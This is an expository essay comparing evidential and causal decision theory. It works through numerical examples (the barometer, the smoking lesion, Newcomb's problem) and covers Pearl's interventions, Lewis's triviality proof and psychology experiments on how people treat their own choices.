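# Counterfactual and conditional reasoning in decision problems, and the dependence between variables

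## Two ways to suppose that an act is done

In a decision problem, someone must choose among several acts without being certain how each would turn out. To weigh an act beforehand, she has to suppose that she does it, in one of two ways. On the *conditional reading*, she asks how probable each outcome is given that she does the act, P(outcome | act). On the *counterfactual reading*, she asks what would happen if she did it, setting aside anything the act would be evidence of.

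The two readings usually agree. Studying makes a pass more likely, so learning that someone has studied is evidence that she will pass. The readings disagree when an act is evidence for something it does not cause. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) ranks acts by their expected value on the conditional reading. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) ranks them by their expected value, letting only an act's effects vary with the act. Philosophers have argued over the two theories since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, in which the act is correlated with a prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the debate from there. Many of the formal tools for stating the disagreement come from statistics, and a barometer can illustrate how they work.

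### The barometer

Suppose that air pressure is low with probability 0.3 and high otherwise. A storm follows low pressure with probability 0.8 and high pressure with probability 0.1. A barometer reads low with probability 0.9 when the pressure is low and 0.1 when the pressure is high. If someone looks at the barometer and sees that it reads low, how likely is a storm?

A low reading has a total probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. Days of low pressure account for 0.27 of that, so the probability of low pressure given the reading is 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.794. It follows that

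P(storm | reading low) = 0.794 × 0.8 + 0.206 × 0.1 ≈ 0.66

Now suppose that someone opens the case and pushes the needle to "low" with a finger. The dial looks the same, but it no longer carries any news about the pressure, and the chance of a storm is what it was before anyone touched the instrument:

P(storm | do(reading low)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, do(a) means an *intervention* that sets a variable to the value a and removes the influence of its usual causes.

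The reading and the storm are *dependent*, or correlated, because learning the reading raises the probability of a storm from 0.31 to 0.66. Neither causes the other. They are correlated because pressure influences both, which makes it their *common cause*. Pressure also *screens off* the reading from the storm, meaning that once the pressure is known, learning the reading doesn't change the probability of a storm. When the pressure is low, for example, that probability is 0.8 whatever the reading. A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, here reading ← pressure → storm.

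A common cause can fail to screen off its effects when the model describes it too coarsely, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out. For example, a model that describes the pressure only as "low" doesn't distinguish a slight drop from a large one. If the barometer had a graduated dial, a needle near the bottom of the scale would be evidence of a large drop, and so of a storm, even to someone who already knew that the pressure was "low".

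The graph also shows how to break the joint probability of all three variables into factors, one for each variable given its direct causes:

P(pressure, reading, storm) = P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

An intervention on the reading deletes the middle factor, fixes the reading at the chosen value, and leaves the other two factors unchanged. On the graph, this erases the arrow from pressure to reading, or *cuts the link*. The table lists every combination before and after the cut.

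| Pressure | Reading | Storm | Needle left alone | Needle pushed to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | yes | 0.216 | 0.24 |
| low | low | no | 0.054 | 0.06 |
| low | high | yes | 0.024 | 0 |
| low | high | no | 0.006 | 0 |
| high | low | yes | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| high | low | no | 0.063 | 0.63 |
| high | high | yes | 0.063 | 0 |
| high | high | no | 0.567 | 0 |

We condition on a low reading by taking the four low-reading rows in the column for the untouched needle and rescaling them to sum to 1. The stormy rows contribute 0.223 of the original total of 0.34, so the probability of a storm is again 0.66. In the last column, the stormy rows add up to 0.31 without rescaling.

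The contrast holds for any act a and any common cause L that a graph of this shape contains. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, set out the two averages, which come in this notation to:

P(outcome | do(a)) = Σ P(L) × P(outcome | a, L)

P(outcome | a) = Σ P(L | a) × P(outcome | a, L)

The sums run over the values of L and differ only in their weights, because conditioning on an act can change the probabilities of its causes, while intervening leaves them unchanged.

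Deleting a factor is legitimate only if the remaining factors stay the same. Wang and colleagues call this assumption autonomy. The assumption is safe for a barometer, because moving the needle doesn't affect the storm. It is less safe in medicine, where a patient who knows she is on a drug may change how she lives, so that the effect of the drug is mixed with the effect of that change.

A more basic problem is that the probabilities do not determine the causal graph. The chain reading → pressure → storm fits the column for the untouched needle as well as the true graph does, because both make the reading and the storm independent given the pressure. If that chain were correct, pushing the needle to "low" would raise the chance of a storm to 0.66. Calculating P(storm | do(reading low)) therefore requires causal knowledge that the table does not contain.

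### Three formulas for the value of an act

Barometer readings are not acts, so this section uses an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal models. Cheryl sometimes suffers from a potassium deficiency, which she cannot detect by introspection. It makes her likely to grab a banana on the way to work and likely to get a migraine, but the banana does not cause the migraine. The deficiency has probability 0.2, and each of its effects has probability 0.9 with the deficiency and 0.1 without it. A banana is worth 1 unit to her, and a migraine is worth −20. The question is whether she should eat a banana.

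The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's formula, the standard one for EDT, weights the value V(O) of each possible outcome O by its probability given the act A:

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × V(O)

To use the formula, Cheryl needs only probabilities for outcomes given acts, not an opinion about what causes what. By the same arithmetic as before, the probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she eats the banana and 0.12 given that she doesn't. Eating has an expected value of about −12 and abstaining about −2.4, so on EDT, at least in this simple form, she should not eat the banana.

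Robert Stalnaker proposed a different weight in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked the idea out and published it. As Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, put it, a person who weighs a major decision does well to ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. Write A □→ O for "if A were done, O would result". Then

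U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O)

Eating the banana doesn't affect whether Cheryl gets a migraine, so the probability that she would get one if she ate it is her overall probability of a migraine, 0.26. The same is true of abstaining. Eating now scores 1 − 5.2 = −4.2 and abstaining −5.2, a difference of exactly the one unit of pleasure the banana gives. Gibbard and Harper took V to measure how welcome the news of an act would be, and U to measure how well the act serves the agent's ends.

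Stalnaker's formula assumes that for every act there is a fact about which outcome would result. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives an example in which the formula fails without this assumption. Someone offers to sell you, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so taking it would lose you either $99 or $100. If nothing settles how the coin would have landed, then "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" and "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" are both false. Both then have probability zero, so the formula gives the bet an expected value of zero, and taking it looks no worse than declining it.

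Lewis avoided the trouble by averaging over something else. A *dependency hypothesis*, K, is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. Whichever K is true, she cannot change it by acting. His formula is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K)

In Cheryl's case, each hypothesis K specifies whether she has the deficiency and the chances that go with it. If she has it, eating the banana is worth 1 − 18 = −17; if she doesn't, it is worth 1 − 2 = −1. Weighting these values by 0.2 and 0.8 gives −4.2, as Stalnaker's formula does. Jeffrey's value can be calculated in the same way, because V(A) always equals Σ P(K | A) × V(A & K). He weights −17 by 0.69, the probability of the deficiency given that she eats, and −1 by 0.31, which again gives −12. So for Cheryl, the theories disagree only about whether her own act may count as evidence about K.

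The agent cannot use just any set of possibilities in place of the Ks. A student might reason that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He has averaged over "pass" and "fail" with fixed weights, although studying changes those weights. Lewis's formula avoids this mistake because it holds fixed only what the act does not affect. The agent therefore needs opinions about causation before she can use the formula.

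Lewis still assumed that the chance of each outcome under each act is determinate. That is enough for the coin, since the chance of heads would be one half whether or not any fact settles how the coin would land. Brian Skyrms's version makes much the same assumption, but uses the factors outside the agent's influence as K. Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce assumed even less and used *imaging*, in which the probability of each possible world where the agent does not do A moves to one or more nearby worlds where she does. Gallow proves that the versions give equal values when their background assumptions hold, and concludes that the founders of CDT agreed on using counterfactuals but disagreed about how to read them and how much is counterfactually determinate.

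Counterfactuals may not track causes. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, imagines that today is his only chance ever to visit the zoo. If he went today, it would be true that a year ago he was one year away from going to the zoo, but if he stayed at home, it would be false. This past state therefore varies with his choice, although his choice causes nothing in the past. Under Gibbard and Harper's definition, the state would not count as causally independent of what he does.

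The example depends on describing last year in terms that include today's choice, and causal decision theorists have ways to exclude such descriptions. According to Gallow, Lewis restricted the relevant chances to occurrences distinct from the choice, while Skyrms stipulated that his counterfactuals hold fixed everything that the choice does not causally influence. Pearl's interventions include the same stipulation. But by adding these restrictions, causal decision theorists concede Dorst's main point that "What would happen if I did it" is not a causal question until someone specifies what to hold fixed, which ordinary English sometimes leaves unspecified.

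The gap between −12 and −4.2 also depends on what Cheryl believes about her own choice. If she is sure that she is intervening, so that the deficiency does not affect what she picks up, then the arrow from deficiency to banana does not apply to her choice this morning. Her conditional probability of a migraine given the banana falls to 0.26, and EDT and CDT agree.

### Why the probability of "if" is not a conditional probability

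Stalnaker's formula would give the same values as Jeffrey's if the probability of "if A, then C" always equaled the probability of C given A. Lewis proved in 1976 that this equality cannot hold in general. As he restated the result in *Probabilities of Conditionals II* (1986), no uniform interpretation of the conditional makes the equality hold, except in trivial cases. The equality has some appeal, because most people asked how likely a storm is if the barometer reads low would answer 0.66, the probability of a storm given a low reading.

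The proof is short. Suppose that some conditional A → C satisfies P(A → C) = P(C | A) for every rational assignment of probabilities in which A has a positive probability. Suppose also that an agent who learns something rationally updates by conditioning on it, and so ends up with another rational assignment. Take any A and C such that A could turn out true with C and could turn out true without it. By the ordinary rules of probability,

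P(A → C) = P(A → C | C) × P(C) + P(A → C | not-C) × P(not-C)

Now think of an agent who has just learned C. The equality holds for her new probabilities too, so her probability for A → C is her probability for C given A. That is 1, since she is already certain of C. An agent who has learned not-C gives A → C probability 0 by the same reasoning. Putting these values into the equation leaves

P(A → C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not-C) = P(C)

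By the original supposition, P(A → C) also equals P(C | A), so P(C | A) = P(C), and A is no evidence for or against C. This is false if A is the low reading and C is the storm, because P(C | A) is then 0.66 and P(C) is 0.31.

Lewis's proof assumes that one fixed conditional keeps obeying the equality after the agent learns things, and attempts to limit the proof challenge this assumption. Pruss shows in *Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities without Triviality* that any probability space can be extended to one containing a new conditional for which the equality holds. This is consistent with Lewis's proof, because the new conditional is tailored to a given probability assignment and need not work for others. Lewis later proposed that the probability of a sentence is conditional on what the sentence presupposes. Daniel Nolan objected in 2026 that this proposal fails as earlier accounts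 did, especially for conditionals nested inside other conditionals. Wolfgang Schwarz replies that the proposal is incomplete but escapes the triviality results.

The theorem covers every conditional that expresses a fixed proposition, whether indicative ("if the needle reads low, there will be a storm") or counterfactual ("if the needle were to read low, there would be a storm"). Lewis (1976), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, endorsed a reading close to Stalnaker's for counterfactuals only. The theorem implies that no meaning of "if" can make U and V agree in every case, unless we reject one of the premises of its proof.

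### Forecasts and full counterfactuals

Statisticians write Y(a) for the *potential outcome*, the value that the outcome Y would take for a given person if act a were done, whether or not it is done. Someone deciding whether to take a drug has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it, and her individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0). The *consistency* assumption says that if she takes the drug, her observed outcome is Y(1), which presupposes that "taking the drug" is one well-defined thing. Her Y(0) is then never observed. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and they mostly respond by estimating averages over a population. The average of Y(1) − Y(0) can be recovered from data if, among people with the same measured characteristics L, who takes the drug is as good as random, and if there is *overlap*, meaning that some people take the drug and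 some don't at every value of L.

An average of this kind is a forecast under intervention. A full counterfactual also uses what actually happened. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bet, which they credit to Peters and colleagues, in which you win $10,000 if you correctly guess a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. In the forecast, heads and tails do equally well on average, so the effect of guessing one rather than the other is zero. But given that you guessed heads and lost, you would have been $10,000 better off if you had guessed tails.

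Pearl's three-step procedure for the second kind of question requires a full structural model, which has an equation for each variable that determines its value from its direct causes and from background conditions that the model doesn't explain.

1. Infer the background conditions from what actually happened. You guessed heads and lost, so the coin landed tails.
2. Change the variable in question. Replace whatever led you to guess heads with the guess "tails", and leave every other equation alone.
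3. Recompute. With the coin still at tails, you win $10,000.

In a forecast, the intervention comes first, and any observations are made in the resulting world. In a counterfactual, the observations come from the actual world, where perhaps nobody intervened, and the change is made afterwards. This procedure does not revise earlier conditions to explain how the supposed change came about. The later examples of the firing squad and the bet on the past require a backtracking counterfactual, which does revise them.

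The barometer's needle read low this morning. If someone had pushed it to "high", the chance of a storm would have been 0.66. Following Pearl's steps, the low reading first puts the probability of low pressure at 0.794, and moving the needle then leaves the pressure unchanged. Two other probabilities are easy to mistake for this result. P(storm | reading high) is 0.13, the chance of a storm on a day when the needle goes high by itself. P(storm | do(reading high)) is 0.31, which is calculated without this morning's reading. The chance is also 0.66 for a person who reads the dial and then turns the needle, because turning it doesn't undo what she learned from the reading.

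The procedure needs the complete model, and data are seldom enough to determine one. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal models considers whether Ted, who was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer, would have avoided cancer without the exposure. Among people like him, the probability of cancer is 0.11 with exposure and 0.06 without it, and exposure is independent of how susceptible a person is.

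If the disease is a matter of real chance, the answer depends first, as it did with the coin, on whether one assumes there is a determinate fact about what would have happened. On Lewis's account, it is false that Ted would have escaped, because he might have fallen ill anyway, but it can be true that his chance of cancer would have been 0.06. In the potential-outcomes framework, Y(0) has a value for Ted, though an unknown one, so "he would have escaped" can have a probability between 0 and 1.

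That probability depends on how the population divides into four types. The doomed get cancer either way, the immune never do, the sensitive get it only with asbestos, and the reverse-sensitive get it only without asbestos. The doomed and the sensitive together make up 0.11 of the population, and the doomed and the reverse-sensitive 0.06. Ted had the asbestos and got the cancer, so he is either doomed or sensitive, and he would have escaped only if he is sensitive. But the doomed could make up anywhere from 0 to 0.06 of the population. If there are none, everyone in Ted's position is sensitive and the probability that he would have escaped is 1. If they make up 0.06, the probability is 0.05 / 0.11, or about 0.45. In an American civil court Ted would have to show a probability above one-half, which lies within this range. A perfect randomised trial that found the same two rates would leave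 the range just as wide, because the same person can't be observed both with the asbestos and without it.

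## The smoking lesion, where a common cause links an act to a disease

Smoking causes lung cancer, but decision theorists often imagine a world in which it doesn't. Stern (2021), in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, calls his version Big Tobacco's Dream. In that world, smokers get lung cancer more often only because a single condition makes people likely both to smoke and to develop the disease. The condition is a gene in Stern's version and a brain lesion in others. The causal graph, smoking ← lesion → cancer, has the same shape as the barometer's, but here a person chooses whether to smoke.

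Suppose the lesion has probability 0.2. People with it smoke with probability 0.9, and others with probability 0.2. Cancer has probability 0.8 with the lesion and 0.05 without it. Someone who doesn't know whether she has the lesion assigns a utility of 1 to the enjoyment of smoking and −100 to cancer. Should she smoke?

Smokers make up 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34 of the population, and smokers with the lesion make up 0.18. The probability of the lesion given smoking is therefore 0.18 / 0.34, or about 0.53, and the probability of cancer given smoking is about 0.45. Among abstainers, the probability of the lesion is only 0.02 / 0.66, or about 0.03, and the probability of cancer is about 0.07. An intervention on smoking leaves the probability of the lesion at 0.2, so the probability of cancer is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20 whether she smokes or abstains.

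| Act | Cancer given the act | Expected value | Cancer under do(act) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0.447 | −43.7 | 0.20 | −19 |
| Abstain | 0.073 | −7.3 | 0.20 | −20 |

With these numbers, she should abstain according to EDT and smoke according to CDT. Causal theorists add that smoking is better whether or not she has the lesion. Smoking is worth −79 and abstaining −80 if she has it, and −4 and −5 if she doesn't. Abstaining would be evidence that she doesn't have the lesion, but it can't remove one. Several prominent evidential theorists accept that she should smoke, and they argue that EDT, properly applied, implies this too.

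### The felt desire

The best-known argument of this kind is the philosopher Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" of 1982. The lesion has to influence her choice, presumably by giving her a desire to smoke, and she can feel that desire (the "tickle") before she chooses. EDT requires her to use everything she knows. Once she has taken the desire into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

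Suppose that everyone with the lesion has the desire, and so does one person in eight without it. People with the desire smoke with probability 0.9 and people without it with probability 0.1, whether or not they have the lesion. This reproduces the original smoking rates of 0.9 with the lesion and 0.2 without it. Two-thirds of the people with the desire have the lesion, so someone who feels it has a probability of cancer of 0.55. That probability is the same whether she smokes or abstains, because the desire screens off the act from the lesion. Smoking is therefore worth −54 to her and abstaining −55. For someone without the desire, the probability of cancer is 0.05 either way, and smoking is still better by 1 if she would enjoy it as much.

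Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains why this works from a causal theorist's point of view. The desire lies on the path from the hidden condition to smoking, so conditioning on either has the same effect. Eells's agent only needs to notice her desire and doesn't need to know this explanation.

She must notice the desire very accurately, however. Suppose she misjudges whether she has the desire one time in a hundred, and she judges that she has it. Her probability of cancer is 0.549 if she smokes and 0.463 if she abstains, because abstaining is some evidence that she has misread herself. The difference multiplied by 100 is 8.6, which is far more than the pleasure of smoking is worth, so on EDT she should abstain. With these stakes, her error rate would have to fall below about one in a thousand before EDT recommended smoking.

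Perfect knowledge of the desire would not be enough if the lesion also weakened people's resistance to it. Among people with equally strong desires, those who gave in would then be more likely to have the lesion, so smoking would again be bad news. Stern reports in *The Chances of Choices* that philosophers now widely accept that such exceptions exist. His example is Newcomb's problem with a predictor who considers both people's inclinations and whether they follow through on them. An evidential theorist could answer that the agent might also feel her resistance weakening. But the agent would need the same access to every other stage through which the lesion affects her choice, and EDT does not guarantee that anyone has it.

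### Whether other people's statistics apply

The probability of 0.45 comes from smokers in general. Some critics of the example object that a person working through a decision problem isn't a random draw from that group, since most smokers never weighed the correlation between smoking and cancer before they smoked.

If everyone in a population follows EDT, knows the figures above and doesn't know who has the lesion, they all abstain. The rate of cancer among abstainers is then 0.20, the same as in the whole population, so abstaining no longer indicates a lower risk. There are also no smokers from whom to estimate the probability of cancer given smoking. The advice to abstain therefore depends on a correlation that would disappear if everyone followed the advice.

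Critics can also ask how the lesion works. If it changes what people want, the agent already has evidence about whether she has the lesion when she notices that she wants to smoke, before she chooses. If it prevents people from acting on their reasoning, advice about how to reason is useless to anyone with the lesion.

A lesion could also fall between these two possibilities, slightly biasing how people weigh reasons without their noticing, but leaving them mostly in control of what they do. Researchers could then find the correlation even among decision theorists who had thought hard about this problem. When Stern describes the evidential theorist's reason to abstain, he covers this case by requiring that the correlation persist given everything the agent knows. If it does, EDT still recommends abstaining. The objection therefore affects which probability an agent should put into Jeffrey's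 formula, but it doesn't show that the right probability will always favour smoking.

Without thinking about causes, it is also hard to say which correlations carry over to oneself. Patients who receive a powerful drug may die more often than patients who don't, because severe sickness causes both the prescription and the deaths. Nobody concludes that a doctor should withhold the drug. Causal theorists face a similar question. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, ask what would justify someone who has data in treating her own acts as interventions. They begin with models that only map acts to probabilities of outcomes, then look for further assumptions, mainly about symmetry, that would support the causal reading.

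### Conditioning on an action to bring the act about

In Cheryl's case, EDT and CDT agreed once she was sure that she was intervening. Glymour and Meek (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that much of the dispute comes down to this point. An agent can condition on an event E, such as that she smokes, or on an event I, an action to bring E about. Adding I to the graph gives

I → smoking ← lesion → cancer

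Nothing else in the graph causes I, and when I occurs, it determines whether she smokes. Experiments create variables like this. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz describes people who take a treatment because an experimenter pays them to, so whether they take it no longer depends on how much they care about their health.

The argument relies on an axiom of causal modelling, the *Causal Markov Condition*. Under it, two variables in a graph are independent unless one causes the other, directly or indirectly, they share a common cause, or they both cause something we have conditioned on. None of these holds for I and cancer, so cancer has probability 0.20 whether I is an intervention to smoke or to abstain. Jeffrey's formula then gives −19 for smoking and −20 for abstaining. On this view the two camps accept the same principle of rational choice but recommend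 different acts because they disagree about whether the act is an intervention.

But the woman in the example has good reason to doubt that she is intervening if the smoking rates of 0.9 and 0.2 describe people like her. Suppose people whose choice the lesion does not influence smoke as often as everyone else, and she has probability q of being one of them. Smoking then raises her probability of cancer by (1 − q) × 0.374. An increase of 0.01 is enough to cancel the pleasure of smoking, so Jeffrey's formula favours abstaining unless she is more than about 97% sure that she is intervening.

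Stern says an interventionist could respond that a choice is genuine only if the other factors in the problem don't cause it, and that the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should set aside the possibilities in which the lesion affects what she does, however likely they are, and choose as if she were intervening. Someone who thinks a choice can have causes in the agent's brain and still be her own will reject the first premise. Stern allows for this reaction and says it could become a new argument against CDT's recommendations.

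Even granting the premise, Stern (2026), in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, finds two gaps in the argument. One is that the Causal Markov Condition constrains objective chances, while an agent has to choose using her own degrees of belief. He imagines two meteorologists, Jim and Kim, one of whom is right about both cities they forecast. Jim puts the chance of rain in New Orleans and the chance of bad air in Shanghai at 0.8 each, and Kim puts both at 0.4. Both treat the two events as independent. If you trust them equally, your probability for bad air is 0.6. Seeing rain in New Orleans favours Jim and raises that probability to about 0.67, although neither city's weather affects the other's.

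An agent who is unsure of the chances in the lesion case could be in the same position. Suppose that, on one theory, the lesion is common and people like her usually choose to smoke, while on a rival theory the lesion is rare and they seldom choose to smoke. Her intervention to smoke would then be evidence for the first theory, and so for the lesion. Stern rules this out with *chance transparency*, which requires a person making a genuine choice to be certain how likely she is to choose each option, so that her choice doesn't favour one theory over another.

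The other gap concerns knowledge of the future. Conditioning on a common effect can make independent causes dependent, though this is sometimes harmless for Glymour and Meek. Stern imagines a planet where two genes each cause shortness. One also promotes smoking, and the other promotes cancer. Muggsy is short and dislikes smoking. If he abstains, he is less likely to have the smoking gene, so the cancer gene is more likely to explain his height. Smoking is therefore good news for him even though it shares no cause with cancer. An intervention to smoke would not be good news, because it would give no evidence about which gene he has.

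Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be born underweight. Either smoking or a genetic condition could be the cause, and the condition is much worse for the baby. Even an intervention to smoke is then evidence against the condition, because it would help explain the low weight she already knows about. Jeffrey's formula could therefore favor taking up smoking, even though smoking can't change the baby's genes. Stern proposes that she condition on an intervention that produces the low weight, instead of on the low weight itself, because such an intervention is no evidence about either cause.

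He considers justifying the remedy with *chance indifference*, the requirement that every option in a genuine choice has the same chance. He concedes that this requirement may be too strict, since upbringing, genes and personality incline people towards some options. It fits the smoking lesion especially badly, because the example assumes that people have unequal chances of smoking.

Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, goes further than Glymour and Meek and treats the probabilities that follow an intervention as conditional probabilities. Huber distinguishes learning that "she smokes" is true, as we do by observing, from learning that it *has been made* true, as we do by intervening. For an intervention, Huber conditions on smoking together with its direct causes, then averages over those causes using their original probabilities. This is the same average that gave the effect of pushing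 the barometer's needle. Huber further concludes from it that at least one version of CDT is a form of EDT in which the agent uses her total evidence, including the fact that she is bringing the act about.

Huber also offers a version that requires less causal knowledge. The agent conditions on all the background variables, meaning those that nothing else in the model influences, instead of on an act's direct causes. She needs to know which variables these are, but she doesn't need the causal graph. In a deterministic model, however, the background variables determine whether she smokes. In any background where she would abstain, smoking has probability zero, so the usual ratio formula leaves the probability of cancer given smoking undefined. He notes that such undefined probabilities can arise, and that one can always consult the causal model. But consulting the model requires the causal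 knowledge that this version was supposed to avoid.

A causal theorist may also doubt that the averaging step counts as conditioning. Vassend reports the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock's point that do(a) isn't an event in the original probability space, so it can't be conditioned on. Huber's rule averages conditional probabilities, but it weights them by the lesion's original probability, which ordinary conditioning on smoking would revise.

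### Vassend's case for doing nothing

Vassend worries that EDT can be reconciled with CDT too easily. If an evidential theorist may adopt any conditional probabilities she likes, she can stipulate that the probability of cancer given smoking is 0.20, without appealing to Eells's felt desire. Vassend therefore looks for a real difference between the theories in examples where no hidden cause links the act to the outcome.

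Your computer works most of the time but occasionally freezes. There is no repair shop nearby, and you don't know how to fix it. You should leave it alone, for two reasons:

1. Leaving it alone won't change the probability that it works.
2. Trying to repair it will lower that probability.

You can reach this conclusion without knowing exactly how likely a botched repair is. Vassend's more formal example has a hidden state U, which influences a setting X, and a good outcome E that occurs exactly when the two match. A thermostat could work like this, with U as the weather, X as the heating and E as a comfortable room. Suppose that half of all days are cold and the thermostat chooses correctly 90% of the time. The room is then comfortable with probability 0.9. Fixing the heating permanently on or off lowers that probability to 0.5. In interventionist CDT, doing nothing is an act that leaves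 the graph and all its probabilities unchanged, so both claims are true.

Vassend argues that the two claims can't both be true in EDT. The first claim becomes P(E | leave alone) = P(E), and the second becomes P(E | meddle) < P(E) for each way of meddling. But P(E) is the average of E's probabilities given each act, weighted by how likely the acts are. An average of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 is below 0.9 if meddling has any weight. Conditioning on more variables, as Eells does, won't help, because there is no common cause here to screen off.

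The contradiction arises only if the agent gives any weight at all to meddling, as a person who is still deliberating normally would. Vassend assumes only that some assignment of probabilities to her acts would fit the rest of her beliefs, not that she actually makes one. The assignment on which she is certain to leave the system alone always fits. Both claims are then consistent, because Vassend allows probabilities conditional on acts that have probability zero.

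An evidential theorist can also give up the first claim and say that leaving the computer alone *raises* the probability that it works above her overall probability. Vassend accepts that EDT then gives the right advice, but he sees a serious drawback. If the computer has failed about once every three weeks, it is natural to give a probability of 2/3 to its working next week. The evidential theorist has to give a lower probability, to allow for the chance that she will tinker with it. She therefore can't form a view about anything she could influence without also forming one about what she will do.

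This drawback seems small. The computer's record comes from weeks in which nobody tinkered with it, so 2/3 is the probability that it works *given that she leaves it alone*, which is the number EDT uses. If her flatmate might try to repair it, everyone would agree that she should lower her overall probability that it works, and it isn't clear why her own possible interference should be treated differently.

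Some of Vassend's critics reply that EDT is a rule for acting on conditional probabilities and doesn't have to explain where they come from. Vassend answers that EDT doesn't differ substantively from CDT without some restriction on how people justify those probabilities. That is a reasonable complaint against philosophers who hoped that EDT would let them avoid relying on causation. But on his own account, the two theories can still make the same recommendation about the computer.

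### How people treat their own choices

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but don't cause it. In the first of two experiments, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the students believed the research was about athletics, and the researchers misled them into thinking their tolerance was a sign of their health. Some students heard that a healthy heart increases tolerance after exercise, and others heard that it decreases tolerance. In both groups, students tended to shift their tolerance in the direction that signalled good health. Most denied doing so on purpose, and those who admitted it were less confident that the result was a good sign.

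In the second experiment, 315 undergraduates considered whether they would vote in an election. Some read that the result would depend on how many supporters of each party turned out, so a student's own vote would be a sign that like-minded people were voting too. Others read that voters without a party would decide the election. A single vote had the same causal effect in both versions, but more students said they would vote in the first version.

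The voting result is easier to read as evidential reasoning than the cold-water result. A student who knows that she kept her arm in the water just to get a good result has learned nothing about her heart, so the result is good news to her only if she doesn't see the act as deliberate. Psychologists disagree about how people deceive themselves in this way. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, contrast the view that self-deception is only biased judgement with the view that one part of the self manipulates the information available to another. In *Real Self-Deception*, Mele (1998) rejects the comparison between self-deception and deceiving another person, and lists Quattrone and Tversky among the researchers influenced by that comparison.

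In *The causal psycho-logic of choice* (2006), Sloman and Hagmayer propose that people making deliberate choices reason much as CDT requires, treating the choice as an intervention, so that the chosen event is no evidence about its usual causes. *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (Hagmayer and Sloman, 2009) reports four experiments that support the proposal. In the first two, participants chose according to the causal structure behind a scenario rather than the statistical relation between acts and outcomes. In the other two, they treated choices and interventions similarly.

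Saito and Shimazaki (2010), in *Causal reasoning in decision making*, tested the theory independently. They gave participants a common-cause model and asked for probabilities after a deliberate choice, an intervention or an observation. The estimates for choices resembled those for interventions, as Hagmayer and Sloman would predict. However, the estimates didn't reflect differences in base rates, and in a second experiment, which varied the strength of the causal links, participants neglected the common cause. A careful causal theorist wouldn't reason this way, because if half the population had the smoking lesion instead of a fifth, the probability of cancer under either intervention would rise from 0.20 to 0.425. The participants may have correctly cut the link between act and cause but forgotten that the cause still affects the probability of disease.

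Later experiments help explain why students in cold water might behave differently from participants reasoning about a described scenario. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman and colleagues (2010) asked people to track a dot as quickly as they could, and told them that speed was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. Participants deceived themselves only when the feedback on their speed was vague. Precise values made it harder for them to treat something they were doing as something they were merely observing.

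*Effort denial in self-deception* describes an experiment close to the original cold-water study. Women tolerated pain for longer or shorter, depending on which predicted good skin in the future, but their ratings of their own effort implied the opposite. The proposed explanation is that people divide their belief between two causes of an act, their own free choice and factors outside their conscious control. They can then give more weight to the second when the act would be good news.

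## Newcomb's problem, where the act is linked to a prediction

In the lesion case, a bodily condition linked the act to the bad outcome. In Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised, the link is a prediction. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor forecast your choice, and she put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected you to one-box. In the past she has been right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. Nothing you do now will change what is in the opaque box.

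On the conditional reading, your choice is strong evidence about the contents:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good. If her accuracy is x, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000x and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000(1 − x) + 1,000x. The two are equal at x = 0.5005, so conditioning favours one-boxing at any higher accuracy, even one barely better than chance.

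The argument for taking both boxes uses the same payoffs as the argument for taking one. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, present the two arguments as different ways of dividing up the possibilities.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

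In the first two columns, two-boxing *dominates*, meaning that it pays more whichever column is actual. In the last two it doesn't, and one-boxing has the higher expected payoff because of the predictor's 99% accuracy. The example of the student who saw no point in studying showed that dominance reasoning fails when the act affects which column is actual. Here the choice is evidence about whether the box is full but has no effect on it, and the two sides disagree about whether this evidential link is enough to make the dominance argument fail.

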